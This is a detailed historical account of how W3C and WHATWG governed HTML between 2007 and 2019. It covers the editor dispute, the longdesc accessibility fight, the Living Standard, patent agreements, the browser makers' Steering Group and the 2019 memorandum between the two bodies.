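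A few participants wanted to start with a blank page and adopt WHATWG's text one section at a time. Stachowiak answered that only a small minority held this view, and not strongly. Philip Taylor (2007) did not want W3C to believe that everyone was happy to leave HTML's future to "a 3-browser consortium". When someone complained that HTML5 lacked a standards organisation's credentials, Sivonen (2007) said he cared more about technical merit and working code.

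### The dispute over a single editor

The co-chairs did not object to the text or the name. On 18 April Connolly wrote that they would be delighted to have Hickson as one of the editors, but were "not satisfied" with having him as the only one. The next day Wilson explained that a sole editor "sets up a dictatorship, benevolent though it might seem". HTML 4.01 had three editors and CSS 2.1 had four. In his experience, one editor worked well on a contested specification only when that person was "completely impassive", and Hickson had strong opinions.

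Wilson also had "a severe concern" about who would control the text. Hickson treated the W3C group as one source of comments among many, whereas Wilson believed the group had to own its specification once it had copied the text from WHATWG. As Microsoft's representative, he also objected that Hickson worked for one of the company's largest competitors, but he said this mattered far less to him than the danger of giving one editor sole control.

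Hickson answered within the hour that he could edit for W3C only if both groups used the same document. Editing WHATWG's specification was already a full-time job, and he did not intend to give it up. He also would not wait for formal decisions before making changes. He already expected HTML 5 to take 15 years to become a Recommendation, and thought that waiting for them would make it more like 50. If the group preferred another way of working, he would take part without being an editor.

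Hickson denied that he wanted absolute power. Earlier that month, he had argued that a group of hundreds could not vote on every sentence. He said the editor should instead base the text on everyone's comments and explain his choices, and the group should overrule him if most of its members were still unhappy. He added that WHATWG's members had never used their power to overrule him. He meant this as reassurance, but someone with Wilson's concerns could equally have taken it as a sign that the check was too weak.

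Sivonen supported Hickson because he thought one person writing from the group's feedback produced the best specification, even if others would enjoy writing parts of it. Stachowiak warned that extra editors might slow the work or make it worse, and complained that nobody had publicly nominated any. Terje Bless preferred an editor with less at stake, or several editors who each handled a part, and thought Hickson would be more useful if he were free to argue for his own views.

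Stachowiak also suggested a compromise in which both groups could publish the same document if its editors agreed to follow the W3C group's decisions. This depended on the two groups wanting the same things, and the arrangement broke down when they later disagreed.

### The decision

On 27 April Connolly put the proposal to the group as three questions, with Hyatt added as an editor alongside Hickson. Wilson had asked for a second editor, but Hyatt would hardly counterbalance Hickson, since he worked for Apple and had signed the proposal. A "yes" on the text meant only a willingness to use it as a basis for discussion. A "no" counted as a formal objection, but the chairs could still pass a question after considering the reasons for any objections.

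A little over a quarter of the participants answered. Carlson (2007) reported 88 votes for adopting the text, 4 against, 7 who went along with the result and 3 abstentions. At the San Jose workshop three years earlier, most voters had opposed extending HTML. The two results are not directly comparable, because the workshop drew people from phone companies and XForms vendors, while the new group was open to anyone and Hickson had recruited for it among WHATWG's readers.

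The most detailed objection came from John Boyer, who had defended XForms in San Jose and now chaired W3C's Forms Working Group. Boyer (2007) wanted the question to name XForms as a basis for review alongside WHATWG's documents. The two groups' charters provided for a joint task force on forms, and he argued that starting from Web Forms 2.0 would settle design questions before the task force had discussed them. Connolly had some sympathy with the view that the vote had come too early, but doubted that a new one would bring much more agreement.

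On 9 May Connolly announced "a critical mass of support" for all three parts, "though not quite consensus". Participants had withdrawn some of the objections about XForms, and the chairs thought the group could address the rest over time. So they adopted the name HTML 5, appointed Hickson and Hyatt, and asked them to copy WHATWG's drafts to W3C's server. The contributing companies and W3C's host institutions would own the copyright jointly, each with full rights, so the browser makers could keep publishing the text elsewhere.

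The group soon disagreed about what it had decided. In November, when Hickson wrote that the group had adopted the WHATWG draft "wholesale", Taylor replied that it had accepted the draft only as a starting point for discussion. Taylor was formally right, but the discussion was now about Hickson's text, and anyone who wanted it changed had to persuade him or get the group to overrule him. By February 2009, W3C's own draft contained detailed rules for building the tree (W3C, *Tree construction*, 2009).

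### The end of XHTML 2

For more than two years, W3C worked on two successors to HTML, XHTML 2 and HTML 5. On 2 July 2009 it announced that it would let the XHTML 2 group's charter expire at the end of the year. W3C's head of communications told members that this would speed up HTML 5 and make W3C's position clearer (Jacobs, 2009). W3C increased its HTML staffing only slightly, from the equivalent of 1.2 full-time people to 1.45. It also replaced Steven Pemberton, who had worked on XHTML 2, as head of its HTML activity.

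Pemberton responded in *XHTML2: not dead* (2009) that the group had followed its original charter, which was to create the next HTML as a set of XML vocabularies with a clean migration path from HTML 4. He said its members had asked authors and other users what was wrong with existing practice, and had listed problems with forms, accessibility, support for different languages and ease of writing, among others. They then designed modules that people could implement and test independently, and planned to package them as XHTML 2 at the end.

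Many of those modules were already in use. British local governments ran sites on XForms, and the OpenDocument format for office files included it. Google and Yahoo supported RDFa, a set of attributes for adding structured data to a page. W3C's accessibility specialists had adopted the Role module, which is used to specify what an element is for. Pemberton also denied that XHTML 2 needed browser support. PHP, a language for generating pages on a server, had succeeded without it, and authors could likewise write in XHTML 2 and use a server or a script to convert their pages into something browsers could display.

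Opera and Mozilla had also planned to use scripts, but only to fill gaps in Internet Explorer until browsers supported the new features themselves. Under Pemberton's plan, every browser might need the conversion permanently. The converted page would still have to work as HTML, so somebody would still have to define and improve HTML, as WHATWG was doing. The success of the modules shows that they were useful, but not that anyone needed to combine them into a new language for web pages.

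Sivonen, who disclosed that he was paid to work on HTML5, gave the opposite account in *An Unofficial Q&A about the Discontinuation of the XHTML2 WG* (2009). He wrote that none of the five leading browsers was implementing XHTML 2, and that only a research browser had ever tried an early draft. He considered the language already dead because it broke compatibility without offering compelling new features. Authors who wanted XML could use the XML syntax of HTML5.

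That syntax did not preserve everything XHTML's supporters cared about. XML namespaces let anyone add elements to a page without their names clashing with someone else's. W3C's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about the future of XHTML* (2009) acknowledged that HTML 5's ordinary syntax had no equivalent, and that the working group had not agreed on one. Whether to include RDFa was also undecided. The Role module was likely to move to the HTML group, while several other XHTML 2 documents would end as notes with no official standing.

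According to Pemberton, W3C's Advisory Committee had voted to keep funding the group, but W3C's management closed it. He planned to finish XHTML 2 outside W3C and invited anyone to join, since the membership rules no longer applied. WHATWG had started in much the same way, but its founders made browsers and owned their drafts. One reader asked Pemberton how he would continue when W3C and its hosts held the copyright.

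## 2009 to 2012: the standard without versions and the split between the two groups

After XHTML 2 ended, W3C had a single successor to HTML 4, which Ian Hickson was also writing for WHATWG. He received bug reports on both copies through the same W3C system. Hickson (2012) later explained in *Administrivia* that he accepted or rejected them using browser shortcuts, which added W3C's required boilerplate only to replies about W3C's copy. The groups differed mainly in what people could do when they disagreed with him.

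At WHATWG, people could only try to persuade the editor. According to the group's FAQ, quoted in *Operation convergence*, a web developer's account of the split, he read e-mails, blogs, forums and research and then made the design decisions. People could keep sending arguments until nobody could change his mind. There was no voting, and the FAQ described the process as "not a consensus-based approach". WHATWG's members could overrule him in theory, but he said in 2007 that they never had.

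W3C's chairs could overrule Hickson, which partly answered the 2007 objection that a sole editor would be a dictator. By 2010 the chairs were Sam Ruby, Paul Cotton of Microsoft and Maciej Stachowiak of Apple. Stachowiak had sent the group the proposal to make Hickson editor.

### How W3C could overrule the editor

W3C expected a flood of comments once HTML5 reached Last Call, and its rules obliged the group to answer every one. In October 2009 W3C drafted a procedure for this, and Stachowiak formally proposed it to the group on 28 October. It worked as follows:

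1. Someone who finds a problem files a bug report, preferably with at least one suggested solution.
2. The editor accepts or rejects the suggestion and gives a reason.
3. The commenter closes the bug, reopens it with new arguments, or escalates it to an "issue" for the whole group. If the commenter does nothing, the editor's answer stands.
4. The chairs ask for a volunteer to write a change proposal. If nobody comes forward within a month, or the volunteer misses the deadline (normally one more month), the editor's answer stands and the question waits for the next version of HTML.
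5. The volunteer writes a summary, a rationale, the exact edits, and an account of the good and bad effects. Other members can write rival proposals.
6. The group discusses the proposals, and their authors revise them to win support.
7. If one option seems to have consensus, the chairs announce it and invite objections. If they receive few objections, and only weak ones, that option becomes the group's decision.
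8. Otherwise the chairs can hold a poll, and then affirm or overrule the editor's answer.
9. If they overrule it, they reopen the bug and the editor has to make the change. A commenter who loses can make a formal objection, which W3C's Director eventually decides.

The chairs usually decided the poll in step 8 by weighing objections rather than counting votes. In July 2010 Stachowiak added to a new version of the policy that the chairs would look for the proposal "that draws the weakest objections", so a minority with better arguments could win. W3C called the chairs "a kind of court of appeals" in a short summary.

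The procedure demanded much more work from a critic than from the editor, who could reject a suggestion in a few lines. The critic had to write a detailed proposal on time or lose by default. The first draft also did not explain how anyone else could object once the original commenter had accepted an answer. A later version, W3C's *CVS html5/decision-policy* (2013), let anyone dissatisfied reopen or escalate a bug.

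### The longdesc dispute

A chart or a map may need several paragraphs of description, too much for the `alt` attribute, so HTML 4 had a second attribute, `longdesc`, for the address of a longer text:

`<img src="sales.png" alt="Sales by region" longdesc="sales-text.html">`

A page looks the same with or without the longdesc attribute, but a screen reader can use it to offer to open an image's description. Hickson's HTML5 draft left the attribute out. Opponents escalated the matter in February 2008, before the escalation procedure existed. In January 2010, the chairs gave members until 14 February to submit alternatives to a proposal to restore it (quoted in Powers, 2010).

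On the last day, Hickson (2010) argued in *ISSUE-30 counter-proposal* for leaving `longdesc` out, and under "Negative Effects" he entered only a question mark. He cited one study in which use of `longdesc` was on the order of 0.1 per cent and over 99 per cent of the values were wrong. A survey of screen reader users suggested that more than 90 per cent did not want to get descriptions this way. Page authors could instead put the description on the page, link to it, or use `aria-describedby`, an attribute that connects an element to text elsewhere on the page.

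The working group's accessibility task force disagreed with him by 19 votes to 6. According to the recommendation that Ruby (2010) forwarded, the task force preferred to restore `longdesc` fully but would accept a compromise in which the attribute was valid and a program that checks pages would warn authors about it.

On 11 August 2010 the chairs sided with Hickson in W3C's *Working Group Decision on ISSUE-30 (longdesc)*. They first rejected the compromise, because it would have required browser makers to support an attribute while discouraging authors from using it. They considered existing support in some browsers a weak argument for `longdesc`, and the many wrong values a weak argument against it. They also gave little weight to the accessibility guidelines, United States federal standards and Dutch law that mentioned the attribute, since guidelines and laws can change. The one strong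 objection they found was that nobody had described a use that specifically required `longdesc`.

Shelley Powers, who had issues of her own before the chairs, complained in Burningbird's *Strategic designs in a strategy-less environment* that they had disregarded their own task force and outside rules that made the `longdesc` attribute mandatory in some cases. When another member asked why the chairs had not given more weight to W3C's accessibility guidelines, Ruby replied that they had evaluated the arguments people gave them, and that the proposal for `longdesc` had not mentioned the guidelines. This followed the policy, but it meant that blind users' access to charts could depend on how well a volunteer had written a proposal.

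The chairs could reopen a decision if new information came up, and supporters of `longdesc` wrote the missing use cases. The chairs reopened the issue on 2 March 2011, as Ruby (2011) told a member whose formal objection was still pending. They then put off the decision, and members were still arguing about the delay in April 2012 in a thread with Cotton. The task force eventually developed `longdesc` as a separate extension to HTML5.

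Apple tried to stop the `longdesc` extension in August 2014. It argued in its *Formal Objection to advancing the HTML Image Description document* that authors often forget to update a separate description when they replace a picture, and that they could instead make the picture itself accessible or describe it in the page. Apple wanted W3C to publish the document as a note instead of a Recommendation, or at least to tell authors not to use the attribute. It also believed there was "no consensus within the community of browser engine implementors" in favour of `longdesc`.

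W3C rejected these arguments in October. It said that most pictures do not need a long description, so the attribute's rarity proved little. Many of the useless values seemed to come from badly configured authoring tools, it said, and readers could choose not to open them. It also said that none of Apple's alternatives told a screen reader unambiguously that a description was available. Finally, it cited an HTML5 design principle that puts users' needs before authors' needs, and authors' needs before implementers' needs. W3C published the extension as a Recommendation on 26 February 2015 (W3C, 2015).

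The supporters of `longdesc` won at W3C seven years after they had escalated the issue, but they did not persuade the browser makers. Opera had supported the attribute by 2009 and Firefox was planning to in 2013, yet the Japanese web company Mitsue-Links reported in December 2014 that support was still poor. Apple refused to implement it in its browser engine, WebKit, or its screen reader, VoiceOver. Steve Faulkner, an accessibility specialist who usually took W3C's side against Hickson, wrote in August 2014 that `longdesc` was "not a viable solution" for the web in general if WebKit and VoiceOver would not implement it. WHATWG never restored the attribute.

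### The Living Standard

In January 2011, while the `longdesc` issue was waiting to be reopened, WHATWG renamed its text from "HTML5" to "HTML". It would now treat the text as a "living standard", which the editor changes continuously and never declares finished. WHATWG also gave up separate stages such as a call for comments or a call for implementations. W3C still planned to publish a fixed version called HTML5.

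In *HTML is the new HTML5*, Hickson explained that the 2009 plan was to publish a finished snapshot in 2012. But demand for new features stayed high, so WHATWG would have had to keep adding to HTML before it could call HTML5 complete. He thought it made no sense to still call the text a draft when it was more mature than any previous version of HTML. People had also started using "HTML5" for anything to do with web standards.

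W3C had just unveiled a logo for HTML5, and some readers took WHATWG's announcement of a name change as a snub. Hickson wrote that WHATWG had intended to change the name the year before and had worked without versions for years.

### Who needed a fixed version

Browser makers had little use for versions. An engine renders any feature it supports, regardless of the version an author declares. In Lawson and Foliot's published debate, *HTML as a Living Standard*, Bruce Lawson of Opera pointed out that a page labelled as HTML 2 could still play a modern `video` element. Checking first which elements belonged to HTML 2 would only slow the engine down. Another Opera employee commented on WHATWG's blog that browser makers always worked from the latest text, and that features they had already shipped would not change radically.

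Some web authors feared that a standard without versions gave browser makers too much freedom. Lars Gunther, who followed the debate, described a finished specification as a bargaining chip, because authors could demand that a browser maker implement all of it. They could hardly demand full support for a text that had no final form. Another reader worried about phones, which people often keep long after the manufacturer has stopped updating the browser.

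John Foliot, who ran the accessibility programme at Stanford University, argued in the same debate that versions were for authors. A small firm could follow WHATWG's changes from week to week, but a large one had many teams, long projects, temporary staff, and editing software to keep up to date. His example was Drupal 7, a system for managing websites, which nearly a thousand people had worked on for almost three years. He said they needed a stable target. Chris Adams replied that he had never seen a Drupal site pass W3C's checker, and that this had not stopped anyone from building great sites. In practice, authors checked whether a feature worked in the browsers their visitors used.

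Authors could not find out whether a page was valid by testing it in browsers, though. A commenter called Alohci pointed out that Hickson changed the text first and people reviewed it afterwards, so a page might become invalid without warning and then valid again. Backwards compatibility did little to protect authors from this. Browser makers would have refused to break existing pages, so Hickson could not casually change how browsers handled them, but he could change the rules on what authors should write without affecting any browser.

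The lack of versions was a problem for lawyers because a contract has to refer to something definite. One commenter on WHATWG's announcement wrote that people cite specifications in contracts and product descriptions, and that a text which could change at any moment did not deserve to be called a specification. WHATWG kept every past revision, so a contract could cite the text from a particular day, but nobody had reviewed that text as a finished whole. Patents were a more serious problem, since W3C's royalty-free patent policy covered its numbered version and WHATWG still had no equivalent policy.

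Public purchasers, including the governments and the United Nations that Foliot mentioned, had the same need as other large organisations. They also had to follow laws, which could conflict with the standard. In some places, for example, the law still referred to `longdesc`, an attribute that Hickson had dropped from HTML. A fixed version would not have prevented this conflict, because W3C's own HTML5 draft also left the attribute out, but with a numbered version purchasers could at least have known which rules a supplier had followed.

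The two sides were mostly talking about different users of the standard. Browsers ignored version numbers, as Lawson said, but Foliot was also right that contracts, courses and checking tools depended on them. For a while it seemed that both sides could have what they wanted, with WHATWG developing the language and W3C publishing fixed copies. This arrangement required the two texts to have the same content.

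### Two texts with different rules

The two groups' texts had already begun to diverge. W3C had moved parts of HTML5, such as the interface for drawing on a page, into separate documents. WHATWG tried to match this for a time but found the number of versions confusing and went back to a single text.

The more important differences came from the chairs' decisions. In February 2011 they decided that the specification should link to a document on how browsers pass HTML to assistive technology. Hickson left the link out of WHATWG's copy, explaining there that the document was incomplete and contradicted his text. In March 2012 the chairs accepted Faulkner's proposals on three issues about the `title` attribute, whose text most browsers showed only when the user pointed at an element with a mouse. Faulkner wanted the specification to stop recommending the attribute where people using a keyboard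 or a touchscreen would miss the information. W3C's text changed, but according to Faulkner's article for The Paciello Group, the accessibility consultancy where he worked, Hickson rejected the same changes at WHATWG without debating them.

By then the procedure had worked as W3C intended. The chairs had overruled Hickson, the editor, and W3C's text followed their decisions. But the procedure bound him only in his work for W3C, so anyone who lost an argument at WHATWG could win an appeal to the chairs and still find the old rule in the WHATWG text, which was the one browser makers read.

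### The letter of July 2012

On 19 July 2012 Hickson told WHATWG's mailing list that he and the W3C chairs had decided to divide the work. WHATWG wanted to fix mistakes as it found them, add features and keep up with browsers, while W3C wanted to take a snapshot through its formal process. Hickson would edit only WHATWG's text, and somebody else would edit W3C's specifications for HTML5, drawing and microdata, a way of labelling the data in a page.

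The two groups also had to divide the bug reports. Hickson and W3C's staff ran scripts that copied every report so each group had its own set, and called this "operation convergence". W3C's copies had no owner until it appointed new editors. *Operation convergence* describes what happened to its author's suggestion for an attribute that would delay image loading. A new W3C editor postponed it to a later version, while WHATWG's contributors debated it at length in a separate discussion, which the author thought probably repeated many of the same points.

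Hickson hoped that work on the Living Standard would now speed up, "resuming the pace it had before we started working with the W3C". W3C's new editors would finish HTML5 while the W3C group began on its successor. Faulkner expected that successor to take most of its instructions for browsers from WHATWG, wherever browser makers intended to follow them. He did not expect lasting differences in those instructions, because both groups would eventually have to describe what browsers did.

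### Was WHATWG's text the canonical one?

In his letter, Hickson described WHATWG's work as developing "the canonical description of HTML". Faulkner objected the next day that this made the Living Standard sound more correct than HTML5. He argued that browser makers had no special authority over good authoring practice, and that W3C's advice on tables, the `title` attribute and accessibility was more accurate because it accounted for what browsers supported.

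Hickson conceded more than his letter had suggested. He had meant only that WHATWG gave priority to describing what browser makers had implemented over what anyone wished they had. He wrote that being canonical was a goal, and that others would have to judge whether WHATWG had reached it. He also wrote, "No Web tech spec has any special claim to authority on any topic." He agreed that browser makers should not decide what counted as good authoring practice. But he did not accept W3C's rules either, and he called its separate document on alternative text "largely bogus" wherever it contradicted WHATWG's.

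WHATWG's text had gaps even as a description of browsers. In his article, Faulkner gave the example of the `command` element, which had been in the text for years although no browser supported it. Mozilla built a menu feature using an element, `menuitem`, that the text did not contain. Apple and Microsoft were also still settling some of WHATWG's additions for drawing in W3C's group. Browser makers evidently treated WHATWG's text as their main reference without following all of it.

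WHATWG promised on its wiki to keep its requirements the same as W3C's as long as the W3C group did not show "any serious lapses in judgement". Faulkner replied that W3C's group could make the same promise about WHATWG. He said the rules for authors had diverged because each group thought the other had already shown such lapses.

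## 2012 to 2018: two competing HTML standards and the browser makers' patent agreement

After the July 2012 split, W3C's new editors began turning Ian Hickson's text into a numbered standard. W3C published HTML5 as a Recommendation in October 2014, HTML 5.1 in November 2016 and HTML 5.2 in December 2017. WHATWG kept changing its Living Standard throughout.

Getting HTML5 through W3C's process was laborious. Paul Cotton, one of the group's chairs, said that resolving 4,000 "errors, ambiguities, and controversies" had taken 45,000 messages, according to Redmondmag's *HTML5 W3C Recommendation* (2014). W3C thanked Hickson first, as "the principal architect of the HTML5 specification", in its *Open Web Platform Milestone Achieved with HTML5 Recommendation* (2014).

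### Who copied from whom

Most of the text moved from WHATWG to W3C. W3C's editors copied many changes directly from WHATWG's repository between October 2015 and January 2016, according to the change log of their draft *HTML 5.1* (2016). They also made their own changes, such as removing several features that browsers did not support and limiting the `accesskey` attribute, which sets a keyboard shortcut, to a single character because browsers already did.

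Copyright made this a one-way arrangement. WHATWG let anyone reuse its text. In April 2014 Hickson said this let programmers paste passages into their code and teachers paste them into tutorials. He added that if WHATWG ever became a bad steward, as he thought W3C had in the early 2000s, its successors would not have to start from nothing. W3C did not let others publish modified versions of most of its specifications. Its agreement with Invited Experts also forbade "branching", or working on a rival version that might cause confusion. Alex Russell of Google took this to mean that Anne van Kesteren could not edit W3C's DOM standard unless he stopped editing WHATWG's.

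Hickson accepted that W3C had a legal right to copy WHATWG's text, but he called publishing a competing version "plagiarism". W3C's HTML draft listed seven editors, and he asked how much of it each had written, or even read. Chris Wilson, who had moved from Microsoft to Google, disagreed. He thought W3C's DOM draft made its origin clear, though he conceded that another W3C copy did not (Wilson, 2014). Sam Ruby, a chair of W3C's HTML group, argued in *WHATWG/W3C Collaboration* (2014) that an open licence and an unmet need were enough to justify a fork. He also thought W3C was wrong not to use an open licence itself.

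WHATWG's editors protested again in January 2016, in a joint statement that van Kesteren (2016) published as *W3C forks HTML yet again*. They said that the HTML community had "soundly ignored" W3C's version and should continue to do so. The next month, a developer named Roy Walmsley complained that he could not tell from either organisation's website which of their two DOM standards was current. Van Kesteren (2016) replied that W3C's was an outdated fork, and that he had not known W3C had made it a Recommendation.

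### What the differences cost

The `hgroup` element is a documented case of a difference that caused trouble for a software company. It grouped a title with its subtitle, so that the two counted as one heading:

`<hgroup><h1>Leeds station</h1><h2>Maps and departures</h2></hgroup>`

W3C removed the `hgroup` element from its HTML5 draft in 2013, but WHATWG kept it. In its list of differences, W3C says the element lacked implementations and use cases and encouraged bad markup. Daniel Glazman ran Disruptive Innovations, a very small company that made editing software for web pages and e-books. Glazman (2013) complained that he first had to decide which standard to follow, and might then have to remove `hgroup` from his products.

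Glazman blamed the Living Standard for changing too fast for a small company. But it was W3C that had dropped `hgroup`, so his example is better evidence of the problems caused by having two standards. His stronger argument was that his customers, who included banks and car makers, wanted a text that stayed the same for at least 12 to 24 months so that someone could test an application against it.

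W3C's version was sometimes more useful to web authors. WHATWG's text described an "outline algorithm" that set a heading's level by how deeply it was nested inside other sections. W3C warned that no known browser or screen reader implemented it, and told authors to choose the right level themselves, from `h1` to `h6`. Bruce Lawson, who became a W3C editor in 2017, used this example in *Editing the W3C HTML5 spec* to argue that browser makers should work from WHATWG's text but that authors might be better served by W3C's. Domenic Denicola, an editor at WHATWG, replied that Lawson had misunderstood the algorithm, which was advice to authors and not a requirement for browsers. He admitted that it was bad advice and that correcting it was one of 654 open issues.

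### Why browser makers cared about patents

Browser makers mostly worked from WHATWG's text. According to Telerik, a maker of developer tools, David Baron said that Mozilla tended to follow it wherever the two standards differed. W3C's patent policy still gave browser makers a reason to want its copies. Hickson gave "Patent policy" as the reason in July 2012, when someone asked why W3C published a version of a specification that nobody seemed to care about.

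If a company owns a patent on a way of synchronising subtitles with video, and a standard requires browsers to do it that way, any browser maker that follows the standard infringes the patent. Lawyers call such a patent claim "essential". The owner could wait until millions of pages relied on the feature, then sue or demand a fee for every copy of the browser. A company that helped write the standard could even steer it towards its own patents. A careful browser maker therefore wants everyone involved to promise in advance not to charge.

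W3C obtained these promises from organisations that joined its working groups. Under W3C's *Patent Policy 20170801* (2017), each member of a group had to license its essential patents free of charge for the whole Recommendation, including parts that others had written. A member that wanted to exclude a particular patent had to say so within 150 days of the first draft. W3C also refuses to approve a Recommendation if it knows of an essential patent that is not available on these terms.

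The policy could not bind companies that never joined. Wilson gave the example of Eolas, which had sued Microsoft over a patent on interactive content in web pages. But the policy covered the browser makers' largest competitors. Henri Sivonen, who worked on Mozilla's browser, wrote in *Thoughts on HTML5 Becoming a W3C Recommendation* that HTML5 was important because some very big companies had promised not to use their patents against it. He thought people should not oversell the Recommendation for any other purpose, partly because W3C had approved it with relatively few tests.

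### What the community group of 2012 covered

WHATWG had tried to get patent promises of its own. On 23 April 2012 Hickson announced that it would form a W3C community group, which anyone could join. He said this would have basically no effect on how WHATWG worked. The next day WHATWG (2012) invited people to reconsider if they had stayed away because it had no patent policy.

Community groups used two agreements. People who joined signed a contributor agreement, which covered only the material they contributed. They could withdraw a contribution within 45 days. When a specification was finished, they could choose to sign a final specification agreement, which covered all of it.

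This left two gaps. First, a company could join, contribute nothing on subtitles, and keep its subtitle patent unless it chose to sign the second agreement. Second, most of WHATWG's work still took place on its own mailing list, where people could propose ideas without signing anything. Wilson pointed this out in 2014, after Hickson wrote that WHATWG's patent policy was more coherent than the IETF's.

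The Living Standard also had no final version for the second agreement to cover. A company could hardly promise free use of every patent that might apply to a constantly changing text, because an editor might later add a feature that relied on the company's most valuable invention. Its lawyers needed a fixed text to compare with its patents and a deadline for objecting.

### The agreements of December 2017

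In December 2017 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced a solution in WHATWG's *Further working mode changes*. Their engineers and lawyers had worked on it together over the previous year. Michael Champion later recalled spending several years urging lawyers to move faster on WHATWG, and remarked that the lawyers represented companies that were each other's biggest competitors.

Anyone who wanted to keep contributing after 11 January 2018 had to sign a participant agreement. People who worked in web technology needed their employer to sign as well, since the employer would usually own the patents. David Singer of Apple quotes the patent policy on what the signatories promise (Singer (2019)). Every contributor licenses the patents that apply to their own contributions. Those who join a "workstream", the group that develops a particular standard, also make a promise about the whole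 text, in the form of periodic snapshots called Review Drafts. According to WHATWG's *Workstream Policy*, these work as follows:

1. About every six months, the editor publishes a copy of the Living Standard as a Review Draft. It leaves out any passage that is under a pending objection or needs more development.
2. The editor posts a notice in the standard's public repository. Participants' lawyers then have a fixed period to compare the draft with their patents.
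3. A participant can exclude a patent by filing a notice. If the notice is clear enough, the editor marks the affected passage in the Living Standard.
4. The participants' royalty-free commitments apply to the rest of the draft, and the editor goes on changing the Living Standard.

A new feature may therefore wait six months or more before every participant's promise covers it, but the people who contributed it have already licensed their own patents. Browser makers and authors are supposed to ignore Review Drafts and use the Living Standard. WHATWG published the first five Review Drafts in 2018. Denicola announced them in *First set of Review Drafts published* and told anyone who was not interested in patents to skip the announcement.

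The new policy removed the browser makers' main reason for needing W3C's HTML. WHATWG also adopted a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and change its text if they give credit, so W3C could still publish its own version.

### The Steering Group and its four seats

The four companies also signed WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017), which made them the organization's Steering Group, with "final say in all matters regarding the WHATWG". The group appoints the editors and can overrule or dismiss them. Most decisions need no vote, but if a member asks for one, two thirds of the members, or three of the four companies, must approve. Admitting a member or amending the agreement requires unanimity.

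Participants can appeal an editor's decision to the Steering Group. They must first describe the problem publicly, suggest a solution and try to settle the matter with the editor. If that fails, they send the group a summary, and it decides "in its sole discretion". WHATWG advises people who disagree with an editor to show that the standard does not describe how browser engines work together now or will soon. This favours arguments about what browser makers will build. W3C had approved `longdesc` over Apple's objection because it placed users' needs above implementers'. A similar appeal to the Steering Group would probably have failed.

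The announcement says that the Steering Group can invite another company if its engine gains "significant mindshare and market share". The agreement requires a member to develop one of the core browser engines and distribute it widely. All existing members must agree that a candidate meets this test, and they promise not to reject a qualified applicant for anticompetitive reasons. The group can have no more than seven members.

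Opera had co-founded WHATWG but did not meet the test. In 2013 it gave up its own engine, Presto, and began to build its browser on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. Google developed most of Chromium's engine, Blink. Microsoft had its own engine in 2017 and later replaced it with Blink, but it has kept its seat, and WHATWG still listed the same four companies in March 2026. A change of engine does not automatically end a company's membership, and the other members would have to vote unanimously to remove it.

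Jeff Jaffe, W3C's chief executive, responded warmly in *WHATWG Working Mode Changes*. He wrote that W3C was "flattered" that WHATWG had adopted features like its own, such as a royalty-free patent policy, a review draft and a code of conduct. The Steering Group had invited him to a meeting that month, and both sides wanted a closer partnership. Readers were less pleased, and one pointed out that WHATWG's announcement did not mention W3C at all and accused Jaffe of courting an organisation that wanted to make W3C irrelevant. Jaffe answered that he took the offer of partnership "at face value".

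### The dispute over DOM 4.1

W3C had been copying WHATWG's DOM standard as well as its HTML. On 1 February 2018, it asked for reviews of a new edition, DOM 4.1 (Xue, 2018). The working group then decided, by 14 to 12, to advance it to Candidate Recommendation, W3C's call for implementations. In April, all four Steering Group companies filed formal objections.

In *Google Formal Objection to CR Transition of DOM4.1*, Google said that Chrome would not implement DOM 4.1 and that it knew of no other browser engine that would. DOM 4.1 differed from WHATWG's standard in several areas, including how browsers deliver events such as mouse clicks to scripts. The tests meant to accompany it checked WHATWG's version instead. Google also argued that a 14 to 12 result was not the "significant support" that W3C's rules required. Only one person, from W3C's management, had given an argument in favour, while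 six had given reasons against. The group's chairs had replied that W3C had already approved a charter that included the work.

Lifehacker Australia quotes two of the other objections. Baron, for Mozilla, complained that W3C had never explained why it needed its own version, and that newcomers wasted effort on it because they assumed W3C was the right place to work on the DOM. Maciej Stachowiak, for Apple, pointed out that DOM 4.1 could never leave the Candidate Recommendation stage. W3C required implementations of every feature, and no browser maker planned to provide them.

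The ZDNet article *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards* stresses that the four companies held up DOM 4.1 even though W3C had hundreds of other members. Most of those members had not had a chance to vote on the text, because the 26 votes came from a single working group and, under W3C's procedure, the full membership would review a specification only after somebody had implemented it. Members had been able to review the group's charter, though, so they could reasonably complain that four companies had blocked work W3C had agreed to do.

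But a vote of the whole membership would not have produced a browser that followed DOM 4.1. Hickson had made this argument in 2014, using XForms as his example. The browser makers who disagreed with the design of XForms had left the group, the remaining members had agreed unanimously, and no browser maker had supported the result. W3C also required implementations, so the objectors could stop DOM 4.1 without any special privilege, simply by declining to build it.

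W3C told reporters that it was studying the objections. It was already negotiating with WHATWG, and in May it put members of the Steering Group on a panel at a meeting of its Advisory Committee in Berlin. In June, Philippe Le Hégaret of W3C told its HTML editors how W3C's members had reacted, according to the minutes in *HTML F2F meeting* (2018). The members worried that WHATWG was run by "just four US based browser companies", but on the whole they encouraged W3C to seek an agreement.

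W3C's editors were more doubtful. Steve Faulkner said that neither the Steering Group nor WHATWG's editors included anyone who spoke for people with disabilities or other groups of users. He expected W3C's advice to authors to disappear, because WHATWG had already rejected much of it. Scott O'Hara said he contributed to W3C's text as an equal of the other editors and did not believe WHATWG would treat him as one. Le Hégaret acknowledged that the same four companies would have the final say on any appeal within WHATWG. He said W3C would have to fork HTML again if the talks failed. The talks succeeded in 2019, and W3C never finished DOM 4.1.

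## 2019: the agreement by which W3C gave up its own HTML

W3C and WHATWG signed a memorandum of understanding on 28 May 2019. They had been negotiating since December 2017, and in September 2018 W3C told its members that it would not advance its own HTML and DOM drafts while the talks continued. In the memorandum (W3C, 2019), the two organisations explained that they signed because they thought it was too harmful to let specifications diverge and to have parts of the web community working on different documents.

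### What the two sides agreed

The memorandum's terms on cooperation are only a "voluntary statement of intent". The few binding terms cover matters such as termination, liability and governing law (California's). Neither side can owe the other more than $1,000 in direct damages. Either side can leave on nine months' notice, which gives the other time to renegotiate or prepare to work alone. So W3C could not sue to make WHATWG listen to it, or WHATWG to stop W3C from publishing its own HTML again.

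The central term is that WHATWG develops HTML and the DOM under its own procedure. W3C agreed to give up:

- its plans to release HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1, the draft that all four Steering Group companies had opposed;
- its separate editions of parts of WHATWG's HTML, such as web storage (which lets a page keep data in the browser), WebSockets (two-way connections to a server) and the interface for drawing;
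- its copies of other WHATWG standards, such as the one for notifications.

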